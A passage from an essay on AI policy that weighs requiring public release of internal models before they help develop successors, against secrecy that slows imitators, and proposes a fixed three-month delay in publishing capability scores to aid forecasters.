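Some writers want to close the gap between internal and public models rather than report on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes also requiring that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days of that period. Outsiders could then test each model before it helped develop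 the next.

Requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor would greatly help forecasters, who could measure the model themselves instead of relying on the company's choice of results. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives another reason to want this requirement, which is that rules that apply only at public release may come too late if a company has already used a dangerous model to automate its research. But the requirement would also give attackers access to the model. Anthropic would have had to choose between giving everyone Mythos Preview, which could turn known browser flaws into working exploits, and not using the model to build its successor. Testing by outside evaluators would give forecasters most of the same information at much lower risk.

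### Whether secrecy slows imitators

Laboratories have reason to keep results from other AI developers as well as from attackers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If advanced AI is dangerous and some developers are careless, the better forecasts that come from publishing results might not be worth helping the careless developers catch up.

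The objection is strong for methods, because a rival that learns how a laboratory lowered its model's loss can skip much of the trial and error. It is weaker for methods already used in a public product. SemiAnalysis describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory releases a much better model, and others then work out the key advances and reproduce them. If so, secrecy protects a method best while the model is still internal, which gives companies a reason to keep models internal for longer and so lengthen the lag that misleads forecasters.

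Aggregate figures give imitators less information, but still some. A company that had stopped investing in pretraining might start again after seeing OpenAI's loss fall seven times as fast as before, just as a rival can be persuaded to attempt a task by learning that it is possible. Pachocki accepts that the loss record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. I think he is right about the loss record, because competitors could already test OpenAI's released models and the record doesn't explain how OpenAI trained them.

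Secrecy also slows the spread of safety work. Cotra observes that laboratories find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from published work. When a company redacts how it monitors its models, careless rivals have a harder time adopting similar precautions.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under an agreement between the United States and China, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results. This would end delayed and selective reporting. It would also give every imitator the methods, so the proposal depends on both countries jointly regulating what anyone may build.

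Without such an agreement, a fixed delay would protect most of a laboratory's lead while making forecasts only slightly harder. The laboratory could publish its capability scores exactly three months after obtaining them, whether or not it had released the model, so rivals would see only old figures. Because the lag would be constant, forecasters could still measure the true growth rate. If capability doubled every four months, they could multiply the latest figure by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, to estimate the laboratory's current capability.
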